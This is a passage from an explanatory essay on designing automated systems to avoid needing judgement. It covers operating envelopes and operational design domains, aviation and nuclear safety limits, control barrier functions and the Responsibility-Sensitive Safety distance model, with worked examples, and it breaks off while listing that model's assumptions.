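# Designing Automated Systems to Avoid the Need for Judgement, and What Happens at the Edge of the Operating Envelope

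## The idea of designing judgement away

Engineers who build automated systems must decide what the system will do in an emergency, and some emergencies raise questions with no comfortable answer. One long-standing strategy is to design the system, and the place where it works, so that those emergencies rarely happen. Designers limit speed, load, location or access so that the machine meets only conditions it can handle, and they make it do something simple, such as stop, if it leaves those conditions. Chemical plants, reactors, aircraft and robotaxis all use versions of this strategy.

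The strategy is to design systems so that they don't need judgement, which here means choosing what to do when no rule given in advance settles the case, or when the rules conflict. A surgeon who finds something unexpected halfway through an operation needs a good deal of judgement, while a thermostat needs none.

Arguments about the strategy often start from the trolley problem. In Philippa Foot's original version, a trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can either stay on the track and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Philosophers use the case and its many variants to work out what makes an action right or wrong, but engineers tend to object to the set-up. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, quoted in Paulo's review of *Designing in Ethics*, writes that they find it strange and "would never design such a stupid piece of railway infrastructure". In their view,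 early warnings, automatic brakes and kill switches should have spared the driver the choice. Van den Hoven gave the same answer at a workshop in The Hague, where, according to Waag's *That's just bad design*, he said that the operator at the switch should never have had to choose.

This reply to the philosophers misses the point, as van den Hoven concedes. The thought experiment is deliberately unrealistic, to isolate a conflict. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) criticises a similar argument, which he calls the Not Going to Happen Argument. According to this argument, trolley cases bear only on dilemmas in which someone must come to harm, automated vehicles will not face such dilemmas, and trolley cases are therefore irrelevant to programming them. Keeling objects that the conclusion also requires assuming that a case is relevant only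 if a vehicle will actually face it, which he thinks is false. No real gas is an ideal gas, yet physicists use the ideal gas law to predict how real gases behave. Similarly, an imaginary collision can give us reason to think that killing someone differs morally from letting them die, and that difference may matter on real roads.

None of this counts against the engineers' reply as a policy for building things. Someone can learn about morality from trolley cases and still want better brakes on the railway. Paulo sees no conflict between the two, and a column in Communications of the ACM combines them. It recommends that software engineers use the trolley problem to prompt better design decisions, beginning with how the trolley and the workers came to be where they are.

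People working on self-driving cars gave this reply early. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, said that in millions of automated miles the company's cars had never had to choose between hitting a baby stroller and hitting a grandmother. He argued that a car facing that choice would usually have made a mistake seconds earlier, and that the answer would almost always be to brake (Techdirt, *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up*, 2016). The mileage was weak evidence, since human drivers also go many millions of miles between fatal crashes. Templeton, a commentator on self-driving cars, went further in *Yikes*. Many trolley-style scenarios for cars begin with failed brakes, and Brad Templeton wrote that this would never happen to a robotic car because such cars have two braking systems and test them at every use.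 That claim is too strong, because both systems could fail together.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the federal transport minister, also adopted this idea in 2017. One of its twenty rules for automated vehicles requires designers to build the technology so that critical situations, including dilemmas, do not arise. The measures it listed included restricting vehicles to traffic they can control, better sensors and brakes, warning signals for people at risk, "intelligent" roads, and a defensive driving style. As Kirchmair (2023) recounts in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the commission's report paved the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021.

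### A worked example

Suppose a child steps into the road 15 m ahead of an automated car. The car's software takes 0.5 s to react, and the brakes then slow the car at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. A car travelling at v metres per second covers 0.5v metres before the brakes act and v²/(2 × 8) metres while they act, so its stopping distance in metres is

d = 0.5v + v²/16.

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total needed | Result with the child at 15 m |
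|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) | 4.2 m | 4.3 m | 8.5 m | Stops 6.5 m short |
| 43 km/h (12 m/s) | 6.0 m | 9.0 m | 15.0 m | Stops just at the child |
| 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 6.9 m | 12.1 m | 19.0 m | Hits the child at about 29 km/h |

At 50 km/h the car has only about 8 m left for braking, and it is still moving at 8 m/s when it reaches the child. For a little over a second there is a trolley-style dilemma, in which the car can either brake and strike the child or swerve into whatever is alongside. At 30 km/h there is no such dilemma. The car should brake, and a very simple rule can make it do so.

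Informally, a system's operating envelope is the set of conditions and system states for which its makers designed it and have shown it to work safely. The boundary is the limit of the envelope, beyond which either nobody has shown the system to be safe or nothing can prevent harm. In this example, with a child 15 m away, the boundary is 43 km/h, because braking from any higher speed cannot prevent harm. The margin is the distance between the system's present state and the boundary. The slower car has a margin of 13 km/h, or 6.5 m of road.

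A fallback is whatever takes over when the system leaves its envelope or is about to. It may be a human or a fixed response, which is an action or rule that designers chose in advance for situations outside the envelope. Designers usually intend a fallback to bring the system to a safe state, where it can remain without further decisions or serious danger. A car parked off the road is in a safe state, but a nuclear reactor that has just shut down is not, because its fuel still produces heat that has to be carried away.

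Something close to the example happened on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts. The girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. The taxi was doing 17 mph (27 km/h) on a dry road with a 25 mph limit. She reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the taxi braked to under 6 mph before it hit her, and a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

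With the reaction time and brakes of the example, a car at 17 mph needs 7.4 m to stop, and it will hit a child who steps out any closer than that, however good its software. Driving more slowly shortens this distance but doesn't eliminate it. Waymo's comparison also places the human driver in the same situation as the taxi, so it doesn't address whether a careful driver would already have been going slower, which is what matters most to the engineers' reply. The crash site was about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. At 15 mph, the car would need 6.2 m to stop. Neither Waymo's account nor the NTSB's gives the distance at which the girl came into view, so it is unclear whether the extra 1.2 m would have been enough to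 avoid hitting her.

### Removing the hazard, keeping away from it, or changing the surroundings

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, wanted to remove the danger itself, which slowing down does not do. In a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", he asked whether plants needed such large stocks of flammable and toxic material, or such high temperatures and pressures, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). The approach became known as inherently safer design. His *Inherently Safer Plants* lists its main methods: use less of the hazardous material, use a safer one instead, use it in a less hazardous form, or eliminate the dangerous equipment or operation. The leak at Bhopal in 1984 involved methyl isocyanate, an intermediate chemical that was convenient but not essential to store, and afterwards many companies cut their stocks of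 it drastically. On a smaller scale, a waterworks that controls acidity with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid cannot overdose the drinking water, because the excess gas will not dissolve, so no operator has to watch for that mistake.

Kletz distinguished strictly between protecting against a hazard and removing it. A water spray against fire is active protection, since someone or something has to turn it on and the valves may stick. Fire insulation is passive protection and needs no switching on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can forget to put it back. Only a non-flammable material removes the possibility of fire. By this standard, Templeton's second set of brakes is useful active protection but doesn't remove the hazard.

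Kletz's nuclear example is passive too. A water-cooled reactor usually needs pumps to remove the heat that remains after shutdown, about 6 percent of full load. At Three Mile Island, the American plant that had a serious accident in 1979, the layout of the pipes prevented the water from circulating by convection. Later layouts allow convection to carry 25 percent of full load, enough to remove the remaining heat without a pump or a decision by an operator. Kletz called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas", and noted that some safer equipment brings hazards of its own, such as more moving parts.

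An article from the same institute, AIChE (2014), gives a simpler case. In the early twentieth century, American factories put warning signs on punch presses and taught workers to signal to each other before starting one, but thousands still lost fingers and hands. Ford then built presses that started only when the operator pushed two buttons, one with each hand, so operators no longer had to judge whether their own hands were clear.

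Often designers can't remove a hazard because it comes with the useful part of the job. A taxi, for example, has to move to carry passengers. Designers then keep the system at a distance from the boundary, as with the 30 km/h car, but that makes every trip the car takes slower. A 10 km trip takes 20 minutes at 30 km/h, compared with 12 minutes at 50 km/h. Unlike removing a hazard, keeping a margin also requires knowing where the boundary is. If a wet road halves the braking, the 30 km/h car needs 12.8 m to stop, and its margin falls from 6.5 m to about 2 m even though it is driving the same way.

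Designers can also leave the machine alone and change the world around it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping". In robotics, Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, explains, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher comes with its envelope built in, as a closed box with racks. Factories build theirs around the robots: nobody releases an industrial robot into the world to make cars, as Floridi put it in the Financial Times' *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. He thought that driverless vehicles were getting about more easily mainly because their surroundings suited them better, which was a verdict on the AI of 2011. For the child in the example, enveloping might mean a fence along the pavement, or a street closed to cars at drop-off time. Floridi also saw the cost, that people may have to adjust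 to the machines. The fence makes the child walk to the crossing. (His envelope is a physical space. An operating envelope is broader and also covers such things as speed, weather and the state of the brakes.)

All of these differ from deciding in advance what to do in an emergency. Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, argues in the World Economic Forum's *How self-driving cars can crash ethically* (2016) that people need to think about such decisions, or program them, beforehand. In the case described there, a car cannot brake because a truck is tailgating it, so it must swerve left into a sport-utility vehicle that could probably take the impact or right into a sedan that might not. If an engineer writes a rule to hit the sturdier vehicle, the software exercises no judgement in the emergency, but the engineer has already exercised it, perhaps years earlier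 and without seeing the road, and somebody still gets hurt. A designer who wanted to avoid the choice altogether would have the car open a longer gap in front once the truck closes in, so that gentle braking is enough. That is also an advance decision and has a drawback, but it concerns gaps and journey times rather than which driver to hit.

The German commission held that present technology cannot prevent every accident in mixed traffic, so programmers must make some decisions in advance. It also held that nobody can program a choice between human lives in a way that is beyond ethical question.

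### The avoidance argument

The engineers' reply, spelled out in full, is an argument with four premises:

1. Hard decisions arise almost only near dangerous boundaries.
2. Designers can keep a system away from those boundaries at acceptable cost.
3. The system will seldom leave its envelope, and will notice when it does.
4. A fixed response or a human suffices for the cases that remain.

So the machine needs no judgement of its own.

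The German rules contain nearly all of this idea. Besides the rule on preventing critical situations, they require that a vehicle in an emergency put itself into a "safe condition" without human help, and that abrupt handovers to the driver become virtually unnecessary. The conclusion is only about the machine, and leaves open how much judgement the designers exercise when they set the operating envelope and how much the people on call must exercise when the machine leaves it.

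To refute premise 1, a critic would have to find hard decisions well inside the envelope, where there is plenty of margin but the rules conflict or give no answer, and more margin does not help. Because the premise includes the word "almost", these cases must be common or serious. Keeling mentions several writers who look for them in normal driving, for instance in how heavily a car should brake near a crossing when a pedestrian may or may not step out.

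Premise 2 fails if keeping the necessary distance makes the machine useless. *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, an article in The Conversation by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, observes that a car going faster than walking pace cannot avoid a child who runs out at the last second, and that walking pace is much too slow. At 5 km/h the car in the example stops within a metre, but a 10 km trip takes two hours. The premise also fails if other people's actions can put the machine at the boundary. Keeling cites a car on a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge, and careful driving beforehand may not have helped. Keeling reports Himmelreich's answer to such cases, which is that a slow car is unlikely to face the dilemma and a fast one is unlikely to have enough control left to choose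 between the outcomes. If he is right, the car may still crash, but it will seldom be able to choose how.

Evidence on premise 3 has to come from operating records. Frequent departures from the envelope would count against the premise, and so would rare departures that the system failed to detect. For example, if the software mistakes a wet road for a dry one, it calculates a margin of 6.5 m when the car has 2 m, and no fallback starts.

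Emergencies would refute Premise 4 if no response fixed in advance were good enough across the situations that actually occur, and a human arrived too late or knew too little to do better. In Santa Monica, the human part of the fallback was a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, who called 911 after the collision and later gave the taxi directions to the kerb. Before the impact, the taxi had time only to brake. To refute the premise, a critic would need cases in which braking, or another response the designers had fixed, made matters worse and someone on the spot with judgement would have done better.

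## What an operating envelope is and how it is drawn

The word "envelope" can refer to the limits on the outside conditions in which a system works, such as the weather and the type of road, or to the limits on the system's own states, such as its speed and position. A system can be within one set of limits and outside the other.

A car can be in an unsafe state even in conditions it was designed for. Suppose it is driving at 50 km/h, 5 m behind another car, on a dry street that its makers have mapped. With the reaction time from the earlier example, it travels 6.9 m before its brakes act, so if the car in front brakes and it brakes equally hard in response, they collide. The car has left its safe set, the states from which some available action always keeps the system safe. A car parked off the road in a snowstorm is in a safe state because it isn't moving and nothing threatens it, even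 though its makers never designed it to drive in snow.

The tailgating car should drop back, but a map or weather report wouldn't show that it needs to. The parked car should stay where it is until the snow stops. The limits on following distance and weather affect each other, since a gap that is long enough on a dry road may be too short on snow.

### Outside conditions

People who work on automated vehicles call the envelope of outside conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from SAE International's standard J3016, and the British standards body BSI repeats it in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2020). It defines the ODD as the conditions for which designers specifically built an automated driving system or one of its features. These include, but are not limited to, restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence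 of particular traffic or road features. The AVSC, an industry consortium, groups the conditions more finely, into weather, road surface, road infrastructure, operational constraints, road users, movable roadside objects and connectivity.

Standardland's *ODD* entry gives two examples of operating envelopes. One system drives only on controlled-access motorways with good lane markings, in slow traffic and fair weather. The other drives only by day, within a fixed area, at no more than 25 mph.

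That speed cap is an awkward case because speed is part of the car's own behaviour. When countries were drafting UN rules, China wanted the ODD to cover only the vehicle's external environment, while the UK counted the maximum allowable speed as part of it, according to comments in Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*. In practice, a speed cap fits easily into an ODD because designers can set it before the trip. An ODD doesn't normally cover the gap to the car in front, which changes from second to second.

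The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the draft summarised by the law firm Sidley Austin in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must describe their ODD, including its geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. They must also make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements, so manufacturers draw the limits themselves and must persuade the authorities that those limits are good enough.

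The SAE definition concerns the conditions in which designers intended a system to work, but they may not be able to show that it is safe in all of them. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* says that if developers can't demonstrate enough safety within the conditions they first defined, they may need to restrict those conditions further. For example, a company that hoped its vehicles would drive at night but has evidence only for daylight should exclude night driving.

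### Ships, and who is in control

The shipping industry uses a broader concept. ISO's vocabulary for autonomous ships, *Ships and marine technology* (ISO/TS 23860, 2022), defines an "operational envelope" as the conditions and operator control modes the system is designed for, including all "tolerable events". The conditions include the state of the ship itself as well as the sea, weather and traffic. The control modes cover what the crew or a remote control centre does, from only watching to setting a waypoint directly.

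Ørnulf Jan Rødseth and two colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean had proposed the concept a year earlier. The ODD leaves out human responsibilities, but in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (2021), Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl expected most autonomous ships to share control with people. They define the response deadline as the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe unaided, and the maximum response time as the longest an operator will take to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The operator can leave the controls safely only if the response deadline is longer than the maximum response time.

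They suggest a response time of roughly 20 minutes for a crew that is asleep and 1 minute for a crew that is awake but busy. Suppose that on some stretch of sea the automation can guarantee 10 minutes before the crew must take over. The ship is then inside its envelope if the crew is awake and outside it if the crew is asleep, even in the same weather and at the same speed. An ODD that listed only outside conditions would not distinguish the two cases.

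ISO defines tolerable events as events for which a designed response keeps the system inside its envelope. They can include damage, heavy weather and operator errors. If a ship loses one of its two radars and slows down as its designers planned, it hasn't left the envelope. It goes to a "fallback state" only when it cannot stay inside the envelope, and that state should not carry an intolerable risk. Premise 3 of the avoidance argument needs evidence of how often a system leaves its envelope. Any such count therefore depends partly on which failures the system's makers included in the envelope.

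### Flight envelopes

Aircraft designers draw their envelopes around the state of the aircraft. The main limits are on:

- angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air (if it is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift)
- load factor, which is lift divided by weight, measured in g (if it is too large, the structure may fail)
- bank, the sideways tilt of the aircraft
- pitch, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon
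- speed.

On modern Airbus aircraft, the pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces according to rules called control laws. Code7700's *Airbus Control Laws* describes how the computers limit all five quantities in normal law, the usual one. If the pilot pushes the stick further, the computers still keep the aircraft within those limits.

For the A350, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives a maximum pitch of 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down, and a maximum bank of 67 degrees. Beyond 33 degrees of bank the aircraft tends to roll back towards level by itself. The bank limit is tied to the load factor, which on Airbus aircraft with flaps and wheels retracted may not exceed 2.5 g. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the load factor is

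n = 1/cos φ.

At 67 degrees this comes to 2.56 g, so a level turn at the bank limit also brings the aircraft to its load limit.

These limits spare the pilot a difficult judgement. A crew that suddenly sees a hillside ahead needs to climb as steeply as the aircraft can, but on an unprotected aircraft, pulling too hard causes a stall. Airbus' *Tuning Low Speed Protections* (2023) tells crews in this situation to pull the stick fully back if necessary and rely on the protection. It adds that if a stall warning sounds, they must immediately start the stall recovery procedure, because the computers may have reverted from normal law to a law without the protection.

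All five limits also concern only the aircraft, so a crew can fly level at a moderate speed into a mountain without reaching any of them.

### Nested limits at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants operate under "technical specifications", which form part of their licences. The governing rule, 10 CFR 50.36, is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* section. It requires several kinds of limit, three of which work together:

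| Limit | What it covers | What happens if the plant crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Important process variables, such as pressure, that must stay in range to protect the barriers holding in radioactivity | The operator must shut the reactor down and may restart only with the regulator's permission |
| Limiting safety system setting | The value at which automatic protection acts | The protection must correct the problem before the plant reaches a safety limit |
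| Limiting condition for operation | The minimum equipment and performance needed for safe operation | The operator must shut down or take a permitted remedial action |

The gap between the automatic setting and the safety limit is a margin, and designers can calculate how large it must be. A training manual from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, uses a pressure limit of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, here about 91 bar) as an example. Suppose that in the worst event analysts consider, pressure rises by 50 psi per second, that the protection takes 2 seconds to stop the rise, and that the gauge may read 15 psi too low. These three figures are invented, but with them the highest acceptable setting is

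1,325 − (50 × 2) − 15 = 1,210 psig.

If the plant normally runs at 1,000 psig, pressure can also rise 210 psi before reaching the setting, which leaves room for ordinary fluctuations. A lower setting would increase the margin before the safety limit but cause more unnecessary reactor shutdowns.

Limiting conditions for operation keep this calculation valid. If a sensor or valve is out of service, the protection may take longer than 2 seconds or not work at all, even though the pressure looks normal. The specifications therefore give operators a fixed time to repair the equipment or compensate for its loss. The NRC manual gives 8 days as an example, and describes an approved scheme that lets a plant use a risk calculation to justify a longer period, up to 30 days. The rule also requires regular tests and calibration, because the calculated margin is unreliable if the gauge has drifted.

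Airbus nests its speed limits in a similar way. Pilots normally stay below a maximum operating speed. If a pilot holds the stick fully forward, the A350's protection lets the speed rise past that limit and settle 10 knots below the design dive speed, according to the FAA. If the pilot releases the stick, the aircraft slows back below the maximum operating speed.

In both industries the limits are simple to apply because people did the hard thinking beforehand. Under the nuclear rule, some of the thinking also comes afterwards. A plant that crosses a safety limit must shut down. The operator must then investigate the cause, and the regulator must decide whether the reactor may run again, a decision it doesn't have to make within seconds.

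### How designers find the boundary

The 1,325 psig limit comes from the analysis done before a plant gets its licence. Analysts work out what would happen in a range of accidents, and the technical specifications then keep the plant within the assumptions they used. According to the NRC manual, if the highest coolant pressure in the analysis is 1,325 psig, that becomes the limit. It is the highest pressure the analysts have examined, and equipment won't necessarily fail above it.

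Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) describes how Airbus finds the maximum angle of attack by flight testing. At high altitude, a large aircraft begins to shake as the angle increases. Test pilots fly in direct law, without the normal protections, and increase the angle until the shaking becomes "deterrent for the crew", which defines the limit. They repeat the test at different Mach numbers (speeds relative to the speed of sound), because the limit falls as the Mach number rises. Then they switch to normal law and tune the protection until the aircraft stays within the limit even when the pilot pulls the stick fully back.

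The limit that a computer enforces on every later flight therefore depends partly on test crews' sense of how much shaking is too much. This is reasonable, because trained pilots in a planned test are much better placed to judge that than an airline crew in an emergency, but it means the judgement is made earlier, not eliminated.

A boundary can also change with experience. Under the nuclear rule, equipment needs its own limiting condition if operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown it to be significant to public health and safety. Designers learn from experience only after plants have run for some time, and sometimes only after something has gone wrong.

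None of these methods covers everything that can happen, so it helps to classify situations as known safe, known unsafe or unknown. Suppose a robotaxi company has tested its cars thoroughly in rain, has found that heavy snow hides the lane markings from the cameras, and has never driven the cars in freezing fog. Rain is known safe, heavy snow is known unsafe and freezing fog is unknown. A cautious designer puts only rain inside the envelope. With just two categories, the designer would have to call freezing fog safe, which is reckless, or unsafe, which hides the fact that a few weeks of testing might show whether the cars can handle it.

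Excluding everything unknown limits a system more when more of its environment is unknown. The limits are tolerable for a reactor vessel, which has a limited number of variables and has been studied for decades. They are much harder to accept for a car on city streets. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call such an environment an "open context", meaning that nobody can specify it fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. It contains rare cases that designers haven't thought of, and it changes over time. A street that was known to be safe for a car's software may no longer be safe after thousands of electric scooters arrive.

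Some unknown situations also look familiar. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare, which distorts camera images, and manhole covers, which can cause false radar echoes. Both can occur on a dry, mapped street in daylight, with every ODD attribute within its limits. Designers can only exclude conditions they have thought to list, such as freezing fog, and a car that checks only that list will not detect any others.

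### Envelopes, specifications and training data

An envelope describes where a system should work, while a specification describes what it should do there. In June 2022 more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees moved them. That September a robotaxi stopped on the city's streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, treat these as failures within the operational design domain (ODD). The cars behaved unacceptably even though the weather and streets were acceptable. Tighter limits on weather or location would have prevented such failures only by keeping the cars off those streets.

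The draft UN regulation contains specifications of this kind as well as its requirements for the ODD. For example, the system's driving must not cause a collision, and if the system cannot avoid one, it must aim to make it less severe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "operating envelope specification" to mean a structured description of the driving environment, designed for people and software to use in calculations.

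A specification can be incomplete even where the envelope is clear. Rueß and Burton describe a "semantic gap" between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. One cause they list is that machines take over decisions that would otherwise call for human intuition or ethical judgement, which nobody knows how to specify. If they are right, a car can be well within its ODD and still meet a case that its rules don't settle, the kind of case a critic of premise 1 needs.

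An operating envelope is also different from the model's training data. The makers of a car might include night driving in its ODD even though only 2 percent of the training images were taken at night. They might also train it on pictures of snow from another city but exclude snow from the ODD. Even good coverage guarantees little, because, as Rueß and Burton point out, a neural network can give wrong answers on examples from its own training data, and tiny changes to an input can change its output. Training data also doesn't limit which inputs a model will respond to. A network trained to recognise pedestrians in daylight will still produce an answer for a dark, blurred image, and the answer may be nonsense. Someone therefore has to define the envelope separately and test the trained model across it.

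### A moral operational design domain

The limits described so far concern what a system can do safely. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues at Delft University of Technology (2021) proposed adding limits on what it ought to do, and they call the result a "moral operational design domain". They illustrate the difference with a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but in most cases ought not to be.

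They aim to keep people in control of AI systems, and so morally responsible for what the systems do. Designers would first use interviews, workshops and reviews of earlier cases to identify the people affected and their moral reasons, and then build in constraints. For an automated car, the reasons might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving elderly people more independence. The group's other example is software that scores job applicants from video interviews, using facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. An employer may want more applicants and less discrimination, while applicants may want control over how they present themselves. The software can score someone with facial paralysis, but arguably it shouldn't.

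Some of these constraints are easy to enforce. The group suggests geofencing, which keeps a vehicle out of a mapped area, and protections modelled on those in aircraft. But it expects the borders of the moral domain to "remain blurred", because morally relevant features are hard to quantify and people disagree about them. For example, a computer can't measure how respectfully an interview treats an applicant and compare the result with a limit, as it can with an aircraft's angle of attack. The group mentions probabilistic guarantees on outcomes as a possible substitute but doubts that they would hold in real use.

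Judgement is needed mostly in deciding where to set a limit, and some of the resulting limits are precise. A robotaxi company might decide that its cars should not pass a school at drop-off time, even though they are able to. It could then exclude those streets and hours from the cars' operational design domain, and the cars would need no moral judgement to comply. But people would first have to weigh the children's safety against the delay to passengers, and they might reasonably disagree about how many streets to exclude.

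Where no such rule is available, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to decide whether and when a system should depart from its moral domain, and to be able to conclude that an AI system is unacceptable in some settings. For example, an employer who could not find a fair way to score applicants' faces would have to go back to interviews.

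## When staying inside the envelope is provably enough

For some machines, engineers can prove that a simple rule keeps the machine inside its safe set for as long as it runs. Such a proof is the best support for the avoidance argument, because a machine that never leaves its safe set never has to choose between harms. The proofs are short, and most of the difficulty is in their assumptions.

### Sets that a system never has to leave

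A state can be harmless now and still be unsafe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in two feet. So to define the safe set, a designer has to know what the brakes can do as well as which events are forbidden, such as touching the wall.

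Control theorists call a set of states forward invariant under a rule if a system that starts in the set and follows the rule always stays in the set. A set has this property if every state in it has at least one available action that keeps the system in the set, and the rule always picks such an action. After each step the system is still in the set, so such an action is available again. If no state in the set is a collision, a system that starts there never collides. It also never faces a forced harm, meaning a state in which every available action ends badly, because the set contains no such states.

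The largest set of this kind is the "viability kernel". It depends on the machine as well as the surroundings, so worn brakes shrink it even if the road stays the same. A robot that never moves also stays in its safe set, so proving that a system stays in its safe set is useful only if the system can do its job there.

Real machines move continuously rather than in steps, so designers describe the set with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero at the boundary and negative outside. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo proved that, for smooth enough functions, the set is invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point on the boundary. That is, a system that reaches the edge must be moving along it or back inwards.

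### Slowing down before the boundary

Nagumo's condition restricts the system only at the boundary itself. A robot could satisfy it by driving at full speed up to the edge and then stopping instantly, which no real robot can do. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a method that applies a limit everywhere in the set. A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available action satisfies

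dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. Far from the boundary h is large, so it may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

Take a robot driving straight at a wall, let h be its distance from the wall in metres, and let α(h) be 0.5h, with the 0.5 measured per second. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes

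v ≤ 0.5h.

The robot is allowed to drive at up to 10 m/s when it is 20 m from the wall and up to 2 m/s when it is 4 m away. If it always drives at the limit, its distance from the wall after t seconds is 20e^(−0.5t) metres, which is 7.4 m after 2 seconds and 13 cm after 10, but never zero, so it never touches the wall.

Designers can apply this condition as a filter between the robot's main controller and its motors. In Ames and colleagues' design, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the one the main controller issued, so nobody has to make a decision as the robot approaches the wall. At 20 m, the filter cuts a command of 12 m/s to 10 m/s and passes on a command of 6 m/s unchanged.

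The condition also helps if something pushes the system out of the set. Suppose the designer draws the boundary 1 m in front of the wall and measures h from there. If a gust pushes the robot 0.2 m past the boundary, h is −0.2 and the condition requires h to rise no slower than 0.1 m/s, so the robot has to back away.

Weak brakes can make the calculation invalid. To stay within the limit starting 20 m from the wall, the robot must at first slow down at 5 m/s². If it can manage only 3 m/s², the rule v ≤ 0.5h would still let it drive at 20 m/s when it is 40 m from the wall, although it would need 20²/(2 × 3) = 67 m to stop. The plain distance to the wall is therefore not a control barrier function for this robot, because in some states no available action satisfies the condition.

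Ames and colleagues describe a remedy. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h as the smallest distance from the wall that the manoeuvre would leave. When this robot is x metres from the wall and moving towards it, h = x − v²/6, so it can safely travel at up to √(6x) m/s. That gives 11.0 m/s at 20 m and 4.9 m/s at 4 m. The second speed is more than double what the rule v ≤ 0.5h allowed, so a robot with good brakes that follows the simpler rule approaches the wall more slowly than it needs to.

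According to *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026), researchers first introduced these functions for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. That problem is harder than the wall example because the car in front can brake.

### A safe distance from other drivers

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) worked out what a car must do to avoid ever hitting the car in front. They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), begins with two cars going the same way in one lane, the rear car at speed v and the front car at speed w, and considers the worst case the rear car must allow for.

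The front car suddenly brakes. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a rate a during that time. It covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ. Then it brakes at a rate of at least b, which takes a further (v + aρ)²/(2b). Meanwhile the front car, braking at a rate of at most c, stops within w²/(2c). The rear car needs a gap that covers the difference:

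d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c).

If this is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the model assumes b is smaller than c. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car slows down faster and the gap only shrinks, so it is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s².

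| Part of the formula | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Rear car's travel at its original speed before it reacts | 15.0 m |
| aρ²/2 | Extra travel because it is accelerating | 0.4 m |
| (v + aρ)²/(2b) | Rear car's braking distance from 31.5 m/s | 124.0 m |
| w²/(2c) | Front car's braking distance, which is subtracted | 56.2 m |
| d | Safe distance | about 83 m |

When the gap falls below d, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction, like the proof for forward invariance. The gap must fall below d before any collision, and at that moment the required response is still enough to prevent one. Once the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, the argument repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised this part of the model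 in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proved that no collisions occur.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and road users hidden from view. They then prove that if everyone on the road follows the rules, there are no collisions at all, a result they call "utopia". It depends on four assumptions:

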